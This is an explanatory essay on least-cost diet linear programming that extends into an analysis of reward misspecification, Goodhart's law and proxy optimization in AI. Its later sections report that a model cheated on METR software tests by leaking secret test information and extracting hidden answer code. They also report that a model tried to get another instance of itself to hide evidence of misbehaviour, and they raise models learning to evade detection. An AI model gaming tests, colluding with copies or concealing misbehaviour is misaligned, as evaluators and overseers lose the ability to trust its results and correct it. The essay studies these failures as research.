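Stigler's model had only minimums, and the one maximum in Dantzig's was for calories. Masters, Wallingford and colleagues (2025), in *Are healthy foods affordable?*, set out the form that researchers use now. Write eⱼ for the calories in one unit of food j, E for a person's energy requirement, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ for the lower and upper limits on nutrient i. The problem is to

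minimize c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ = E,

Lᵢ ≤ aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ Uᵢ for every nutrient i,

and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every food j.

Some nutrients have only a lower limit or only an upper limit. *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) uses a version with 21 lower and 16 upper limits on 22 nutrients, as well as the energy requirement.

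Fixing energy exactly can change which foods the diet contains. Wallingford and Masters give an example with corn flour, black beans and butternut squash for a woman who needs 2,330 calories, at least 18 milligrams of iron and at least 700 micrograms of vitamin A. Only squash has vitamin A, so every diet includes 0.94 servings of it. Corn has more iron per dollar than beans, so the cheapest diet would have no beans if 2,330 calories were only a minimum, as in Stigler's model.

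| Energy condition | Servings of corn | Servings of beans | Servings of squash | Calories | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2,330 | 5.89 | 0 | 0.94 | 2,650 | $2.42 |
| Exactly 2,330 | 4.82 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 2,330 | $2.48 |

The first diet provides 320 calories a day too many. Beans enter the second diet because they have about three times as much iron per calorie as corn. The shadow price of energy is now negative, since every 100 extra calories allowed would lower the cost by almost 2 cents. The shadow price can't be negative when the requirement is only a minimum, because raising a minimum never lowers the cost.

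The upper limits include the constraint on salt that Dantzig's model lacked. If sⱼ is the sodium in one unit of food j, a typical limit for an adult is

s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ ≤ 2,400 milligrams a day.

A bouillon cube with 2.4 grams of salt has roughly 940 milligrams of sodium, so this limit would have allowed Dantzig at most two and a half cubes a day, and fewer if he also ate bread or cheese. Unlike his cap on bouillon, the limit covers salt from every source. If his list had included table salt, the program would still have been bounded, with at most six grams of salt in the diet.

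Wallingford and Masters attribute the extreme quantities in early diets to models that often had only minimums, and only for a few nutrients. Their own solution consists of familiar foods that students can imagine eating. However, nutritionists set upper limits only where they have found a serious enough danger, and no standard table of allowances includes a limit for vinegar.

### Five baskets in Copenhagen

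In *Use of Linear Programming to Develop Cost-Minimized Nutritionally Adequate Health Promoting Food Baskets*, Parlesak, Tetens and colleagues (2016) measured how much each added set of conditions costs. They collected prices for 312 foods around Copenhagen and calculated the cheapest day's food for a couple with a girl of four and a boy of eight. Every basket had to supply the recommended calories. The added conditions covered nutrients, including limits on sodium, Denmark's official dietary guidelines, and cultural acceptability. To be culturally acceptable, a basket had to give each family member the same weight of food as the average Dane of the same age and sex ate in each of 13 categories, such as cheese or poultry.

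| Conditions | Cost per day for the family |
|---|---|
| Nutrients | DKK 24 to 27 |
| Guidelines | About twice as much |
| Usual eating patterns | About twice as much |
| Guidelines and nutrients | About twice as much |
| Usual eating patterns and nutrients | About DKK 80 |

Parlesak and colleagues put the first basket at 27 kroner in their abstract but about 24 in their results. It costs about two-thirds less than the last basket, a proportionally larger gap than Locks found in Oklahoma. This suggests that a family wanting to eat well cheaply would save more by following the official advice than by keeping to Danish habits.

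The quantities in the baskets weaken that conclusion. The basket based on the Danish guidelines contains only six foods: low-fat milk, wheat kernels, rye flour, herring, kidney beans and pork kidneys. The model required twice as much fruit and vegetables, by weight, as meat, fish, eggs and cheese. It counted beans as vegetables, so 2,096 grams of kidney beans meet the whole requirement. The family's limit for red meat was about 1.75 kilograms a week, but the basket has more than six kilograms of pork kidneys, so the limit evidently did not apply to offal.

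The basket that met both the nutrient recommendations and the cultural conditions has 33 foods, but it also satisfies them in an odd way. Danes of this family's ages eat 712 grams of vegetables and pulses a day, and the basket contains exactly 712 grams of kidney beans and no other vegetable except potatoes, which have their own category. Its fruits are watermelon, cantaloupe, 159 grams of limes and a few olives. As with the catsup in Locks's diet, the model constrained the total for each category and otherwise minimized cost.

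Parlesak and colleagues recognized that nobody could eat such baskets every day, so they made them more varied by capping each food at a share of its category's usual weight. They lowered the cap in steps from 200 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a category needs at least ten foods to reach its usual weight. The varied baskets had 70 to 134 foods and cost 60 to 125 kroner. Variety alone more than doubled the cost of the nutrient basket. Parlesak and colleagues conclude that linear programming makes it easier to design acceptable low-cost diets, but in their study much of the acceptability came from these caps.

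### From nutrients to food groups

Masters and colleagues searched for English-language studies that minimized the cost of a human diet, and found 54 published between 1945 and 2023. Such studies were occasional until 2012, when they began to appear almost every year. The earlier ones set conditions on nutrients. The Copenhagen study was the first of the 54 to combine nutrients with food groups, and from 2019 some studies used only food groups. The count is probably too low, because the search itself missed more than half of the studies, which turned up in other papers' references.

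The best-known standard of this kind is the Healthy Diet Basket, which averages the food groups in national dietary guidelines. Herforth, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe its contents in *The Healthy Diet Basket is a valid global standard*.

| Food group | Calories per day | Minimum number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Starchy staples | 1,160 | 2 |
| Vegetables | 110 | 3 |
| Fruits | 160 | 2 |
| Animal-source foods | 300 | 2 |
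| Legumes, nuts and seeds | 300 | 1 |
| Oils and fats | 300 | 1 |
| Total | 2,330 | 11 |

An analyst finds the basket's cost in a given country by choosing the required number of foods from each group, starting with the cheapest per calorie, and dividing the group's calories equally among them. If three vegetables are required and the four available cost 60, 70, 80 and 200 cents per 100 calories, the basket has about 37 calories of each of the three cheapest, for 77 cents.

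This is formally still a linear program, with a fixed total for each group and a cap on each item. But it splits into six separate problems with one constraint each, which can be solved by ranking the items, as Dantzig's diet was when it had only a calorie limit. A statistical office can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

The basket does not allow one food group to replace another. If eggs, milk and fish all double in price, a model based on nutrients may switch to beans, while the basket keeps its 300 calories of animal-source food and costs more. Flour cannot displace the other groups either, because starchy staples always supply half the calories. The rule also limits the damage from bad data. A vegetable listed with ten times its true calories would look very cheap and be selected, but it could fill only one of the three vegetable places.

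Requiring more food groups leaves less room for substitution and so tends to raise a diet's cost. The EAT-Lancet reference diet, which an international commission designed to be healthy and sustainable, has 13 food groups. Red meat, fish and poultry are separate groups, so even though the diet is known for containing little meat, its cheapest version must include some of each every day. In 2021 that version cost an average of $4.48 across countries, compared with $3.68 for the Healthy Diet Basket.

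The cheapest item in a food group can meet the group's target badly. The fruit target is in calories, and 160 calories is about 300 grams of apples but only about 50 grams of raisins. Herforth and colleagues found that baskets could fall short of the 400 grams of fruit and vegetables that the World Health Organization recommends where dried fruit, bananas or avocados were cheapest, and about one basket in six did. The method sets no limit on salt, but 97 per cent of baskets met the recommendation for it.

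Dropping the nutrient constraints also leaves the baskets short of some nutrients. They average 95 per cent of adequacy across protein and 15 vitamins and minerals, but reach only 77 per cent for calcium and 82 per cent for vitamin B12. Herforth and colleagues reply that guidelines are supposed to meet needs on average, as people vary their food from day to day, and that linear programs which meet every requirement within 24 hours often produce unpalatable diets. This is a fair defence of the guidelines but a weaker one of the basket, because someone who can afford only the cheapest items can't vary them much. Herforth and colleagues accept that such a person may sometimes need to spend more than the basket costs.

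### Cost and affordability in 2025

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began estimating the cost and affordability of a healthy diet in 2020, as *Measuring food access using least-cost diets* recounts, and now produces the estimates with the World Bank. The costs are in purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, which adjust for differences in price levels between countries. UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) puts the global cost at 4.28 PPP dollars per person per day in 2025, up from 3.44 in 2021 and 2.94 in 2017. Animal-source foods, fruits and vegetables account for nearly 70 per cent of this cost but supply only a quarter of the diet's calories.

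FAO's chief economist said that 2.69 billion people, almost one in three, could not afford a healthy diet, according to The Star's *It's too expensive to eat healthily* (2026). Third World Network reported shares of 66.6 per cent in Africa and 28.9 per cent in Asia. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* reports that the world total fell by over 108 million in a year, while the number in Sub-Saharan Africa rose by 13 million to 954 million.

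These figures are not comparable with the previous edition's, because the 2026 edition weights countries by population, which lowers the average cost, and uses newer poverty lines. For 2024, the World Bank's *Can everyone afford to eat healthy?* gave a cost of 4.46 PPP dollars and about 2.6 billion people unable to afford the diet. The new edition's cost is lower and its number of people is higher, but the diet did not become cheaper, nor did more people become unable to afford it.

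The poverty lines matter because the method subtracts an allowance for other basic needs from each person's income before comparing the remainder with the cost of the diet. In the 2024 edition, this allowance ranged from $0.80 a day in low-income countries to $13.20 in high-income ones. The number of people who "cannot afford a healthy diet" therefore depends on judgments about rent and clothing as well as on food prices.

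Incomes still explain most of the differences between countries in how affordable a healthy diet is. According to Masters and colleagues, the cheapest healthy diet generally costs between $2.50 and $5 a day, whereas national income per person ranges from under $5 a day to over $100.

### A price floor used as a budget

The indicator is meant to find the price below which no healthy diet is for sale. It does not assume that people eat the cheapest eleven items every day, and few would. Requiring the diet to allow for taste, custom and cooking time could raise its cost but not lower it. Teaching nutrition will therefore not solve the problem for a family that can't afford even this diet, and a family that can afford it may still be unable to afford a healthy diet they would accept.

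Masters and colleagues use the benchmark to separate causes of poor diets. Where the cheapest healthy foods are unusually expensive, a government can try to improve farming and distribution. Where these foods are cheap but people still can't afford them, people need higher earnings or assistance. Where people can afford the benchmark but eat something else, the reason may be preferences, advertising or the time it takes to cook. A model that had to resemble what people already eat would make it harder to tell this last group from people who can't afford a healthy diet, because it would include their habits in the cost.

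The floor is only approximate. It leaves out food that people grow, gather or receive as gifts, so some households can eat well for less. In countries that report prices for fewer than about a hundred foods, the price data may also lack some of the cheapest ones.

A more serious objection is that governments use such benchmarks as budgets. Stigler refused to recommend his diet to anyone, but the US government bases food benefits on the Thrifty Food Plan. Masters and colleagues cite reports that official diet costs helped anchor minimum-wage talks between Nigeria's government and trade unions.

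A payment equal to the floor is too small to cover ordinary preferences. Herforth and colleagues point out that a diet with only sorghum and millet as staples would be unacceptable in much of Asia, where a meal means rice. Suppose the benchmark is $3.50 a day, the two cheapest staples cost 5 cents per 100 calories, and rice costs 9 cents. A person who eats rice instead spends 46 cents more a day, and money meant for 30 days runs out during the 27th. Herforth and colleagues mention a variant that weights foods by how much of them people consume, which avoids this problem but costs more.

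Using the benchmark in policy can also help the poor. The World Bank's extreme poverty line was $2.15 a day. Herforth and colleagues estimate that $1.35 of that could go on food, less than half the cost of a healthy diet, and argue that poverty lines should take that cost into account. Because the benchmark is a minimum cost, it can show that an existing standard is too low, as it does here, but not that a payment of the same amount is enough.

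European researchers have tried to calculate budgets that people could live on. *Food Reference Budgets as a Potential Policy Tool to Address Food Insecurity* describes food baskets for 26 capital cities. The baskets are as economical as possible while still being acceptable and leaving some room for choice. *How expensive is a healthy diet in Europe?* tests whether linear programming could produce such budgets if the model accounts for each country's eating habits. In emergencies, people may have to eat the computed basket itself. *Optimizing nutritionally adequate food basket using linear programming in Niayes Households, Senegal* presents a least-cost model for such emergencies and uses the simplex method to cover the needs of every household member.

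## How far the diet problem resembles reward misspecification in learning systems

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that fears of machines taking over the world belonged more to religion than to engineering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a serious problem if people care about one of those variables.

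Dantzig's bouillon fits this description, because his model left out salt. The word "often" is needed because a missing variable goes to an extreme only if that helps the objective, as adding salt did. The model also left out the colour of the food, but colour doesn't affect dry weight, so the objective didn't favour a diet of one colour.

Russell was concerned with learning systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers define. Reward misspecification means that this number does not accurately measure what the designers want. The resemblance to the diet problem is partly mathematically exact and partly loose.

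### Three attributes, two of them in the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented at a conference in 2020) turns Russell's remark into a theorem. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility increases with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The robot improves the proxy step by step, as far as these limits allow.

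If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve the proxy further by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

This outcome need not be bad, since the floor may be acceptable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is certain to be bad. If the set of feasible states with utility at least u is closed and bounded for every u, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, as long as the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

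Suppose a canteen manager has $12 a day to divide among nourishment, portion size and taste. Each attribute gains one point whenever spending on it doubles, so $1 gives 0 points, $2 gives 1 and $4 gives 2. True utility is the sum of all three attributes, but the proxy counts only nourishment and portion size. The canteen starts with half its budget unspent.

| Nourishment | Portion size | Taste | Proxy | True utility |
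|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $4 | 0 | 2 |
| $4 | $4 | $4 | 4 | 6 |
| $5 | $5 | $2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| $5.50 | $5.50 | $1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| $5.95 | $5.95 | 10 cents | 5.15 | 1.82 |
| $5.995 | $5.995 | 1 cent | 5.17 | −1.48 |

At first, the proxy and true utility rise together because the robot is spending unused money. Once that money runs out, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving money away from taste. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers true utility by 3.3. The proxy can never exceed 5.17, but true utility can fall without limit unless there is a minimum for taste. If the manager requires at least $1 for taste, the canteen ends with a utility of 4.92, much better than where it started. With a minimum of 10 cents, it ends slightly worse than where it started. A palatability constraint in a diet model sets the same kind of minimum, and it helps only if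 it is high enough.

The theorem depends on diminishing returns or rising costs. Suppose instead that every dollar spent on nourishment is worth 3 points, every dollar on portion size 2 and every dollar on taste 1, however much the canteen has already spent. The canteen would then spend all $12 on nourishment whether it maximized the complete objective or a proxy that leaves out taste. Leaving something out of the objective can therefore be harmless when everything is linear. The early diet models were linear, but the people meant to eat the diets would have enjoyed each additional serving of beans less.

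Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. That limit does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because an attribute's square rises again as the attribute falls below zero. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, optimizing it leaves the other two at zero and total utility at about 14 out of a possible 20, a real but limited loss.

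The diets match the theorem only in part. The bouillon fits well, because Dantzig valued not being poisoned by salt, but a diet with less salt scored lower. The vinegar does not fit, because the theorem assumes that the robot measures the attributes in its proxy correctly. The vinegar measurement error belongs with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a search to select overestimated items. The theorem also assumes that attributes compete for resources, whereas a single food supplies several nutrients at once. Stigler's 1939 diet supplied four times the required iron because cheap flour and beans contain a lot of iron, even though the excess did not improve the diet's score.

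### Reinforcement learning as a linear program

Reinforcement learning in a finite, fully known environment can be written as a linear program. The system's policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state of the environment. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, μ(s) the probability of starting in state s, and τ(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

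The unknowns are the quantities η(s, a), the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s, with an occasion t steps ahead counting as γᵗ. The problem is to

maximize the sum of R(s, a) η(s, a) over all states and actions

subject to Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a) for every state s′,

and η(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The constraints ensure that the system acts in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Each state-action pair corresponds to a food, its reward to a price, and each state to a nutrient.

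Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this form of the problem in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Their feasible set is the smallest convex set containing all the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions, there are four such policies.

The argument that limits the number of foods in a diet also explains why deterministic policies are enough. With one constraint for each state, a vertex has at most as many non-zero quantities as there are states. Each state the system visits needs at least one non-zero quantity, because the system must act there. So each visited state has exactly one action.

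Adding k further constraints, such as limits on energy use or on the number of accidents, allows a vertex to have up to k more non-zero quantities, so some optimal policy randomizes in at most k states. Extra conditions similarly brought more foods into Locks's diet, where most foods were at their upper bounds.

A canteen that faces the same situation every day, and so has only one state, can serve either of two menus. Menu A scores 8 for fullness and contains 12 grams of salt, and menu B scores 5 and contains 4 grams. Without a limit on salt, the best policy is to serve menu A every day. Adding one constraint, that salt may average at most 6 grams a day, makes the best policy in that state random. The canteen then serves A on a quarter of days, chosen at random, and B on the rest, for an average score of 5.75.

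The example also shows that a limit on an average doesn't protect diners if a single day can do harm. They still get 12 grams of salt every fourth day, on average. Locks's monthly caps had a similar weakness, because they didn't space out the servings of a food.

For most learning systems, the linear program would be too large to write down. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and each unfinished text is a separate state. Developers instead adjust the parameters of a neural network in small steps, which need not lead to a vertex or even to an optimum. The two problems are the same in a small, known environment, but the methods used to solve them are very different.

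### How pushing a proxy further can lower the true reward

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry of linear programming to explain why the true reward can rise and then fall as a system optimizes a proxy.

In a small example, a diet may include up to 4 servings of vegetables and 10 cups of salty broth. The proxy counts one point for each serving and each cup, but a serving of vegetables is really worth 2 points and a cup of broth −1. Starting from an empty diet, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add both foods at the same rate.

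| Stage | Vegetables | Broth | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetables reach their limit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Broth reaches its limit | 4 | 10 | 14 | −2 |

As long as the diet can change freely, the proxy and the true reward improve together, because the directions that raise them are less than 90 degrees apart (about 72 here). Once the diet reaches the limit on vegetables, the only remaining way to raise the proxy is to add broth, which lowers the true reward. Each new limit could force a similar change of direction, and the risk increases as optimization goes on.

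Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping optimization early. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, optimization should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, this threshold is about 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so optimization stops under this rule at 4 servings and 4 cups, the best point on the path.

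The rule can also stop too early. Suppose the true values are the other way round, with broth worth 2 and vegetables −1. The angle is the same, so the rule stops at the same point, where the true reward is 4, although continuing would have raised it to 16. A designer who knows only the angle can't tell which case applies.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems, with 30,400 data points. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3 per cent figure may not apply to real systems, because the proxies were blends of randomly drawn rewards rather than designers' mistakes.

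An ordinary diet program has no such path to watch. Dantzig saw only the final menu of each run, so he couldn't have noticed that a half-optimized diet was better.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds a case that, unlike the diet problems, depends on time. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1,000 points but then commits the system to 1,000 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing, for an average of about 1 point a step. Now suppose the designer also gives 50 points a step for waiting at a stage on the way to the goal, because that stage is useful. The best policy is then to wait there forever and never reach the goal. As with vinegar, one wrong entry moves the optimum to a completely different vertex, but here the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal.

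These newer results extend the earlier ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as well as Karwowski and colleagues, among the works on reducing risk by limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

### Caps and closeness in training

A cap in a diet model corresponds to constrained training, in which developers maximize the reward subject to limits on other quantities. A common method subtracts a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity and raises the penalty while the system exceeds the limit. At the optimum, the penalty equals the shadow price of the limit. In the example of the two menus, the shadow price is 0.375 points per gram of salt, at which both menus score 3.5. The best policy always serves menu A if the penalty is slightly smaller, and always serves menu B if it is slightly larger. A fixed penalty on its own therefore doesn't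 produce the right mixture.

Constrained training, like Dantzig's caps, limits only what somebody has thought of, so the optimum can move to a close substitute, as it did from bran to molasses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that holding every unmentioned attribute at its current level works if the proxy values the mentioned ones correctly. In the $12 canteen example, fixing taste at $4 leads directly to the best allocation. But they acknowledge that protecting a large set of unlisted attributes is hard.

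They also analyse what happens if the person keeps revising the proxy, as Dantzig revised his model after each menu. This works if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, if the robot wastes nothing, and if it moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

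The diet models that stay close to what people usually eat correspond to a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Developers of language models often use the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning as the reference. If p(a) is the new probability of an answer a and q(a) its probability under the reference, they maximize the expected reward minus

β × Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a) ÷ q(a)).

Under the best policy, p(a) is then proportional to q(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ β), where r(a) is the reward for the answer. An answer that the reference never gives has zero probability, and any answer it sometimes gives keeps some probability. The logarithms in the Thrifty Food Plan had a similar effect, which put coffee in the plan for infants.

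Suppose ordinary menus score 0.25 for dry weight per calorie, and a vinegar menu scores 5 because of Dantzig's data error. The reference policy picks the vinegar menu for one meal in 10,000. In a separate choice, it picks a bran menu, correctly scored at 0.42, for one meal in ten.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Probability of the vinegar menu | Probability of the bran menu |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 10% |
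| 1 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

A penalty strong enough to keep vinegar rare also prevents almost all of the real improvement from bran. A weaker penalty allows a little more of that improvement, but vinegar then dominates. The penalty works much better when errors in the reward are small compared with real differences.

Karwowski and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about such penalties. One of their two training methods controlled the strength of optimization with a bonus for randomness, which is the same, apart from a constant, as a penalty for departing from a policy that chooses every action equally often. If true reward fell as optimization strengthened, a stronger penalty would have done better than almost none. By that test, a penalty would have helped in about a fifth of the experiments, counting both methods, and gained nothing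 in the rest. They also report a 2023 study of language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which performance by a trusted standard rose and then fell as optimization against a learned reward continued. The fall was gentler when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data. Better data should help more than a tighter penalty in the vinegar example too.

One might hope to avoid extremes by giving a system an ordinary target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's remark applies when a factory system should simply make 15 widgets. If it minimizes the expected value of (v − 15)², where v is its output, the objective equals

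variance of v + (average of v − 15)².

Getting the average right may take only ordinary work. But the objective also includes the variance, and the post argues that a powerful system could reduce it by stockpiling capacity or taking control of its suppliers. How much this matters depends on what the system can do. In a robust diet model, the same goal only leads to buying several kinds of vegetables.

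### What a solver cannot do

The strongest argument against the analogy is that a linear programming solver lacks abilities that a learning system can have. It has no model of its user, and it applies fixed rules to a table without learning anything from one run that it could use in the next. Dantzig's solver could choose only foods he had listed, whereas a learning system can find actions that its designers never imagined. The solver also could not act. Lanier argued that the dangerous part of any such system is the actuator, the part that affects the physical world. In Dantzig's case, the actuator would have been Anne, because she would have had to buy the vinegar.

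A diet is also easy to check. The whole answer fits on a page, shadow prices prove that it is optimal for the model, and anyone who doubts a constraint can delete it and solve again. A neural network can't be checked in comparable ways, and it may behave differently in situations that nobody has tested.

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much this can matter. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about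 the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

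The apparent score of Dantzig's diet was just as sensitive to how one treats the exploited error. Removing vinegar cut the score by almost nine-tenths, as estimated from typical food values. But Dantzig could have found the vinegar diet's true score by correcting one number. METR cannot correct its result that way, because it doesn't know how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating.

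One can still formally describe cheating as an optimum of the wrong program. The bug is part of the environment, exploiting it is an action, and the score is the proxy. This description is accurate but not very useful in practice, because somebody has to find the bug before adding it to the program.

The analogy is weakest on concealment. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by a model to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour it saw was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. If later models seem to behave much better, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Dantzig's computer could not conceal anything, so if vinegar disappeared from the menu, the diet no longer included it.

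However, a repair process can hide faults even when the system has no strategy. Anne's reading of the menus could remove only the faults she could see. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models on how their written reasoning looks, since doing so could teach them to conceal their intentions. The equivalent precaution for a diet model is to correct the water content of vinegar, which also improves the rest of the calculation, rather than only capping whatever looks strange.

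### Language models that write the program

Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to turn written descriptions of problems into linear programs or similar models, which they then run through an ordinary solver. The comparison with Dantzig is direct here, because the language model now formulates the problem and might omit a necessary constraint, as he did when he set no limit on salt.

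*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, which the software reports because the program crashes or has no feasible solution, from semantic errors, where the program runs but solves the wrong problem. On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, semantic errors were more common. When the language model had three chances to review its work, it corrected 66.7 per cent of its syntactic errors but only 21.4 per cent of its semantic ones. One would expect this gap, because the simplex method does not test whether an optimum is realistic.

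Many of these errors are missing constraints. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a problem of sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The water leaving an intermediate reservoir must equal the water entering it, but the language model left out this condition because the text did not mention it. When they asked the model to formulate the standard version of the problem, it included the condition. Like Dantzig's doctor, who knew about salt but saw no need for a limit, the model could have supplied the missing constraint but did not do so until prompted.

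It is harder to say how often this happens. Liu and colleagues quote earlier rates of 36.0 per cent on NL4Opt, a set of elementary linear programs, and 12.6 per cent on the harder ComplexOR, but these include wrong constraints and badly defined variables as well as omissions. They therefore give only an upper limit on the rate of omissions.

Other studies agree that constraints are difficult but differ on how much of the trouble they cause. *ORThought* (2025), which covers logistics problems, reports that constraints are the most error-prone part of a model. The number of missing elements hardly varied among the three methods it compared, so omission is not a fault of one technique. In *AlphaOPT* (2025), by contrast, constraints accounted for only 16.7 per cent of the lessons from past mistakes in general problem formulation, one of its three categories, while the definition of variables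 accounted for 66.7 per cent. It also found that language models turned "at least" and "at most" into exact equalities, which makes a program too strict instead of too loose. *OptArgus* (2026) lists both faults separately among its error types, along with "missing default business rules", the conditions that people in a trade take for granted.

The usual way of scoring these tests probably misses some omitted constraints. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its optimal value matches the reference value almost exactly. Leaving out a constraint that would not have been binding, such as a salt limit on a diet of parsnips, doesn't change the optimal value, so the faulty program passes. It may fail later, when prices change and the optimum moves.

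The reference answers are not fully reliable either. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), eleven experts checked the test problems, and at least three of them confirmed each error. Error rates were high, and the errors included faulty problem descriptions and wrong reference answers. Some correct programs have therefore probably failed the tests.

Liu and colleagues' remedy includes a check for absurd results, much like Anne's reading of the menu. One language model restates the solver's numbers in ordinary words, and another looks for anything absurd, such as a reservoir that releases more water than it receives. A separate check compares the structure of the program with the original description. The table shows the percentage of problems solved correctly.

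| Problem set | Plain prompt | With both checks |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 64.6% | 96.5% |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 27.9% | 66.7% |
| IndustryOR | 24.0% | 45.0% |

The gains are large, but the checks do not account for all of them, because the method also gives the model a description of the standard problem type before it starts. The model still gave wrong answers to more than half the industrial problems. These figures come from GPT-4o-mini, and Zhou and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 Nano. Both are small models, well behind the best available by 2026, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. Like Anne, though, a second model can catch only answers that look wrong.
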